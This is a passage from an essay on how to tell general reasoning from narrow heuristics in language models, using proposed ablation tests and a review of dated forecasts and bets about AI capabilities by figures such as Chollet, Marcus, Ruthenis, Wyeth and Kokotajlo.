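For the two larger models, the hybrid left 40 to 50 per cent of the improvement unexplained. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models new steps, or a few fixed adjustments may be too crude to reproduce what they do. The researchers acknowledge that the same doubt applies to the imitating models. The hybrid also uses the reasoning model throughout, so it doesn't show what the base model could do alone. All the tests were in maths, so they can't show how far the improvement extends beyond maths.

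### Results that would count against each account

A general ability might consist of many heuristics. A person who adds long numbers uses a memorised table of one-digit sums and a rule for carrying, and few people would call that a collection of special cases. The number of heuristics therefore matters less than how many tasks each one helps with and whether they work together on an unfamiliar task.

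Researchers can test whether a model uses shared machinery across fields or a separate rule for each. They can find the parts that support a skill in one field, then switch them off while the model works in others. Suppose switching off the parts a model uses to spot contradictions in algebra also stops it from spotting them in witness statements and in the rules of a newly invented game. That would be evidence against a separate rule for each field. If each field instead had its own parts for the same job, and switching off one set didn't affect the skill in other fields, that would be evidence against shared machinery.

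Both results need controls. Switching off whatever lets a model read English would ruin performance on every task, so testers should include similarly worded questions that don't involve contradictions. A lack of damage isn't conclusive either, because other parts of the model may compensate, as the remaining arithmetic rules did in Llama 3.

Researchers could apply the same method to a gain instead of a skill. Suppose a new model scores 20 points higher than its predecessor on spreadsheets and 15 points higher on planning journeys. Using only spreadsheet tasks, they find the internal changes behind the spreadsheet gain and reverse them. If the planning score falls by 12 points, the two gains rely largely on the same changes. A fall of 1 point would suggest they are mostly separate. Only the developer can run this test on a closed model, but anyone with enough computing power could try it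 on the published model pairs that Venhoff and colleagues used.

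## Predictions and bets on what language models could not do

Anyone can write down what the next model will fail to do and wait for its release, whereas few people can reverse a gain inside a model. A dated forecast is better evidence than an explanation after the fact, because the forecaster doesn't yet know the result. Some forecasts by both sceptics and enthusiasts have been clearly wrong.

### Lists of failures

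In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published questions that OpenAI's GPT-2 had got wrong. That August he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis did the same for GPT-3. In one example, a thirsty person with a bad cold has accidentally poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. Marcus and Davis took such answers as a sign that GPT-3 had no real grasp of the world.

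The blogger Scott Alexander replied in June 2022 with the post "My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs". GPT-3 could correctly answer most of the questions that GPT-2 had got wrong, and a newer version of GPT-3 could correctly answer most of those that the original had got wrong. Alexander expected the remaining mistakes to disappear in the same way as models got larger.

Marcus and Davis objected that published examples can enter the training data. If a model has seen the juice story along with a discussion of the right answer, its success is weak evidence of general capability. OpenAI also trained its instruction-following models partly on prompts that customers typed, so a famous failure could enter the training data that way too.

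Retesting old failures has another problem, even if the questions haven't leaked into the training data. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 60 per cent of the time, more or less at random. A critic asks 100 questions once each and publishes the 40 that it got wrong. If someone asks the same model those 40 again, it will get about 24 right and seem to have improved.

New examples of the same kind deal with both problems. The critic could write 100 new questions about everyday situations and keep them private until both models have answered. If the old model gets 60 right and the new one 62, the new model's success on the published list came mostly from leaks or luck. If the new one gets 88, it has become better at questions of this kind. Alexander could predict a large rise beforehand, and Marcus a small one. The result still wouldn't show whether the developer had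 trained the model specifically on everyday situations.

A higher score also wouldn't show that Alexander was right about size. OpenAI hadn't announced a larger GPT-3 between the two versions, but it had trained the model further to follow instructions, which probably accounts for some of the improvement on the second list.

Alexander's actual bet, for $100 against a reader, was that by 1 June 2025 an image generator would follow complicated descriptions, such as an astronaut holding a fox that is wearing lipstick. He would win if, for at least three of five descriptions, one picture out of ten was right in every detail. He announced victory in September 2022, but withdrew the claim after readers objected that some of the pictures showed robots in place of people. He claimed victory again in July 2025, with pictures from GPT-4o. His prediction about the pictures was right, but his explanation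 was at best incomplete, because OpenAI credited much of the progress in another image generator, DALL-E 3, to training on more detailed captions.

### Forecasts about ARC

In June 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop offered $500,000 for a system that could solve 85 per cent of the ARC puzzles under the competition's rules. According to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), Chollet believed at the time that language models only seem to reason because they have seen so many similar problems, and that further scaling would never let them do the work of AI researchers. Patel asked him that month what he would think if a model reached 80 per cent within a year. Chollet said this would quite possibly put the field on track for general intelligence, though he would prefer to see it from a model trained only on basic knowledge.

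Six months later the preview version of o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with far more attempts. Chollet called this a surprising and important advance and said that people would have to update their intuitions about AI. He didn't think o3 was a general intelligence, and suggested that it worked by searching through possible chains of reasoning. This explanation was consistent with his argument before o3 that combining language models with search was the way forward.

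He also predicted that o3 might score under 30 per cent on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2, even with a large computing budget. The version OpenAI released scored about 3 per cent. Chollet was right about o3, but other models reached 92.5 per cent by July 2026, so the result was weak evidence of what language models would be able to do a year later. In 2025 he said he had shortened his estimate of the time to general intelligence from about ten years to five.

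*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, is a good example of how to state an open question in advance. The post defined general reasoning as careful step-by-step thinking that also works in novel situations. It named tasks on which language models did badly, including ARC and problems about rearranging coloured blocks, and said that little improvement in the next generation would strengthen Chollet's case. It also gave probabilities:

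| Forecast from 2024 | Probability | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models keep improving on blocks and ARC as they scale | 75% | Improved, though not only through scale |
| Language models alone reach 85% on ARC before hybrid systems do | 10% | Arguably happened with o3 |
| The next generation, with Python and repeated attempts, can reach 85% | 60% | o3 got there first |
| Language models with tools can do original AI research | 65% | No agreed test |

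Four months later, eggsyntax added a note at the top about a new paper, which had found that o1-preview did much better on the blocks problems, even when the researchers disguised the wording. Eggsyntax wrote that this should make readers significantly more confident that language models can reason generally. By then eggsyntax had also found faults in the original evidence. Some disguised problems used nonsense strings that a person could hardly follow, and a reader had pointed out that a paper on planning contained tasks with no solution.

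A common way to grade such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. Lower is better. If we count the first two forecasts as having come true:

(0.75 − 1)² = 0.06 and (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81

The average is 0.44, while answering 50 per cent to everything would score 0.25. Two forecasts are far too few to judge a forecaster, since even a good one should see 10 per cent events happen one time in ten. The second grade also depends on whether o3, which needed 1,024 attempts at each puzzle for its higher score, counts as language models working "entirely on their own". Still, the forecast that missed by a large margin was too sceptical about language models.

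### A bear case with an exception

In March 2025 Thane Ruthenis published *A Bear Case*, which argued that no known way of improving language models would lead to general intelligence. He pictured their abilities as separate points in the space of possible problems, each with a small neighbourhood around it. He argued that models seem to generalize further than this because people don't know which solutions the training data contains. He expected reinforcement learning to make models reliable in certain fixed environments but to fail outside them, and he thought the evidence would rule out other views by the end of 2025.

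Ruthenis predicted that GPT-5 would improve less on GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 had on GPT-4. By Epoch AI's original estimates of capability, the later improvement was slightly larger. But those estimates are built from benchmarks, and Ruthenis had also predicted "meaningless benchmark jumps", so they couldn't prove him wrong. He was also thinking of a much larger pretrained model, and noted that OpenAI seemed to be planning to use the name GPT-5 for something else. If SemiAnalysis is right that GPT-5 was built on GPT-4o, nobody tested the prediction as he meant it.

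Another of his predictions was too optimistic. He mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, although he allowed that it might take years. At the end of 2025, the best models still solved fewer than half of the problems, and much of the progress came in 2026.

Ruthenis made an exception for mathematics. If models solved it, he wrote, he wouldn't know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might no longer hold. He didn't define "solved", so people could reasonably disagree about whether the exception now applies. In 2026 a model settled several open Erdős problems, which he might have found hard to believe, but it failed at most of the others it tried.

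He also predicted that reports of models producing innovations on their own would be misleading or cherry-picked. In one of his examples, the scientists chose a problem they knew had an easy solution, then picked the right idea from several the model had suggested. Those criticisms were fair, but they don't apply to the Erdős benchmark, because Bloom selected difficult open conjectures and software checked the proofs. The five solutions are therefore a counterexample to his prediction, at least in mathematics.

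When a reader asked what would change his mind, Ruthenis linked to a list. Another reader summarised it as finishing a Pokémon game at the first attempt, solving programming, and making people unnecessary for decisions, and complained that a model able to do all this would practically be a general intelligence already, so the list gave no earlier warning. Someone else defended Ruthenis on the grounds that researchers have often thought a task, such as chess, required general intelligence and then built a program that did it without any. But a sceptic who avoids this mistake by asking only for the final result may find out that he is wrong too late for it to matter. The list would be more useful with a few smaller steps, such as a model finishing a new game it hasn't practised, with no more help than a person gets.

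### The bet that Cole Wyeth lost

Cole Wyeth took a similar view in *My model of what is going on with LLMs* (February 2025). He argued that language models must lack some mental function, because they knew more than any human yet had made no new connection in any science. He said he would change his mind completely if a model became the main contributor to a correct and reasonably interesting paper in theoretical physics or pure mathematics.

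Wyeth had claimed that training on the next word makes it essentially impossible for a model to deliberate across words. Within days, a reader pointed out that attention lets later words use what the model computed at earlier ones, so training also rewards computations that only become useful much later. Wyeth replied that this invalidated an important part of his argument. Another reader then explained that the number of layers still limits how long a line of thought can become before the model has to write something down, and Wyeth accepted that he had "updated too far".

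He kept one risky prediction, that long written chains of reasoning would not work as a method of deliberation, because he suspected that nobody knew how to train a model to write steps that help with the task. He later admitted that he had underestimated how far such reasoning could scale, and had been wrong to doubt that reinforcement learning would work with much the same techniques as text prediction. He also wondered whether his hope that the companies would meet more obstacles had distorted his judgement.

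Meanwhile, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had bet Wyeth that METR's estimate of the task length at which models fail half the time would reach eight hours by 2027. Wyeth suspected that much recent progress was an illusion caused by overfitting to benchmarks, and he trusted METR's measurements to reveal this before the estimate got that high.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, settled the bet with an estimate of about 12 hours. Wyeth conceded and said the size of the result surprised him, although for a couple of months he had expected to lose. He now thought it more likely than not that advanced AI would arrive very soon, and planned to change his research accordingly. But he said the bet wasn't the main reason, and that some of his other predictions had held up. Kokotajlo asked him to give the money to the charity GiveDirectly.

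METR's figure was less certain than the concession may suggest. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* warns that the confidence intervals had become enormous because the tests contained too few long tasks. But other results pointed the same way. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a researcher at METR, reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks at least some of the time, and four of them reliably, though each was estimated to take people more than eight hours. In a separate test by Epoch AI, the model rebuilt a 16,000-line program that Epoch thought would take an engineer weeks.

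A more serious problem is that the bet didn't separate the two explanations of progress. Another person who doubted that language models would become generally intelligent had sided with Kokotajlo in advance, and thought that models might reach eight hours by early 2026, or even by the end of 2025. This sceptic argued that a model may be able to retrieve a stored template where a person has to build a new understanding of a problem, and that nobody knows at what task length this stops working. So someone who thought the progress was narrow predicted the score better than Wyeth did.

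Bayes' rule shows how little the bet could settle. Suppose models had an 80 per cent chance of reaching eight hours in time if their gains were general, and a 60 per cent chance if the gains came from heavy practice at software. Wyeth's loss then multiplies the odds that the gains were general by 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.33, which raises a starting probability of 50 per cent to 57 per cent. A win for Wyeth would have lowered it to 33 per cent, so the bet could provide stronger evidence against general gains than for them.

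### Lunt's list for the end of 2027

Lunt published his forecasts because he thought that being right at the end of 2027 wouldn't count unless he had registered them publicly. Most of them say that something will not happen by the end of 2027. Such a forecast can fail at any time but can't come true before the deadline, so a list of this kind always looks worse halfway through than it may look at the end. These are the forecasts with the most bearing on ability:

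| Lunt's forecast | Late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI can beat many video games it hasn't played before | Largely met | GPT-6 Astra scored over 98% on unseen ARC-AGI-3 games when it had a memory, though these are small puzzle games |
| No important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident | Failed, on a plain reading | Astra settled one open Erdős problem in six attempts out of six |
| No clever prose or funny new jokes, except by accident | Pending | No agreed judge |
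| Nobody can make a game of 2025 quality in one month by July 2027 | Pending | Not yet due |
| People broadly acknowledge that language models are levelling off | Pending | No sign of it in the scores on ARC or FrontierMath |
| Models still reason in text, not in hidden numbers | Pending | Could fail until the deadline |
| Most advances don't come from raising general intelligence | Can't be marked | Depends on how one explains the advances |

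The verdict on breakthroughs is debatable because Lunt didn't say how important a result has to be. Bloom chose conjectures that would each deserve a paper in a high-level journal, which seems important enough for most purposes, but Lunt may have had something like a new theory in mind. The words "by accident" are less of a problem here than they were with jokes, because a model that solves the same problem six times out of six isn't relying on luck.

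The forecast about video games is the most revealing, because Lunt expected the models to succeed. He attributes such progress to better memory, reasoning and use of tools, which he doesn't count as increases in general intelligence. An enthusiast could have made the same forecast by assuming that general intelligence would increase. The forecast's success is therefore some evidence that Lunt can predict what models will do, but it doesn't show whether his explanation is right.

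### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Enthusiasts have also been wrong, by expecting too much too soon. In 2023 many people expected simple programs such as AutoGPT, which let a language model give itself tasks in a loop, to produce useful independent agents. A year later eggsyntax described the results as underwhelming, despite the efforts of many start-ups. Ruthenis treats this failure as strong evidence that the models had no real autonomy for such programs to bring out. That goes too far, because better models have since completed long software tasks in similar loops.

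A footnote to *AI 2027* forecast that agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025. New models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached only about 79 to 84 per cent that May, even with several attempts at each problem, and the best score in early 2026 was still 80.9 per cent. Kokotajlo was therefore too optimistic about this software measure, although he was right about another. OpenAI later found flawed problems in the benchmark, so good programming alone may not have been enough to score 85 per cent.

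Company leaders have made bolder predictions. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI might be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. By September, no published industry-wide count was close to that figure. Anthropic has also predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates this prediction in a testable form and puts its probability at about 6 per cent. The post gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but criticises its loose wording and the lack of intermediate predictions that would let readers check in 2026 whether the 2027 forecast is on course.

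Forecasters are sometimes too cautious even when they expect rapid progress. The METR researcher recorded predictions for 2026 on 14 January. With most of the year still to go, the researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that it no longer seemed very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour software tasks at the end of the year.

### What a record of forecasts can show

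Anyone can make forecasters look bad by listing only their mistakes. Readers remember a confident claim that models would never do something they did a year later, and forget the claims that nobody checked. Successes can be selected in the same way. A forecaster who makes 20 independent predictions, each with a 20 per cent chance of coming true, can expect only four to come true, but has a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one right. A fair record includes every forecast a person made on the subject in a given period, with the probabilities, and someone else should score it.

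Bets help because both sides have to agree on terms. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that no more than one of several events would occur by 1 January 2026. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a page on the prediction market Manifold, one event was a score above 80 per cent on every task in MMLU. Another was a training run that used either more than 10^30 calculations or hardware that would cost $1 billion to buy. Traders gave the pair an 8 per cent chance of winning. These terms are much clearer than a prediction that progress will slow down, but a training run could meet the threshold for computation or hardware cost and still produce a disappointing model.

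Forecasters who want to test what causes progress need to predict a difference between two scores. A sceptic who credits special training could predict that the next model will complete 24-hour software tasks but improve very little on equally long tasks in a field without practice environments, such as planning the restoration of an old building. Someone who believes in general gains would predict a clear improvement in both. If both scores rise, the sceptic is wrong, even though the software prediction was correct. Wyeth and Kokotajlo could have added such a condition to their bet, though somebody would have had to build the second set of tasks.

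People often should change their explanations after a failed prediction. Lakatos's test, whether a revision leads to new predictions that come true, helps distinguish an honest revision from one that only protects the original claim. Chollet's revision after o3 passes because he correctly predicted how the model would do on puzzles it hadn't yet faced. Wyeth's first revision also risked being proved wrong. It failed, and he said so. If Marcus responds to each new model only by listing its mistakes, he doesn't risk being wrong, because every model makes some. But in December 2024 he also bet $2,000 against $20,000 from Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027. The ten tasks include writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

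Revised predictions are hardest to judge when they drop almost every measurable claim and keep one that is hard to measure. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers my current AI progress models* imagines a future language model that could do familiar kinds of work that would take a person a thousand years, succeeding half the time, but could not come up with a new idea. The scenario follows a sceptical view to its conclusion, and the author admits that such a system makes little intuitive sense. Success on longer tasks could not refute this view, but a new idea could, if the author said beforehand what would count as one. A good case to start with is the proof of Erdős problem 548, which applied standard techniques in a way that nobody had found before. A sceptic who says that this was not a new idea should be able to describe a proof that would count as one before a model produces it.
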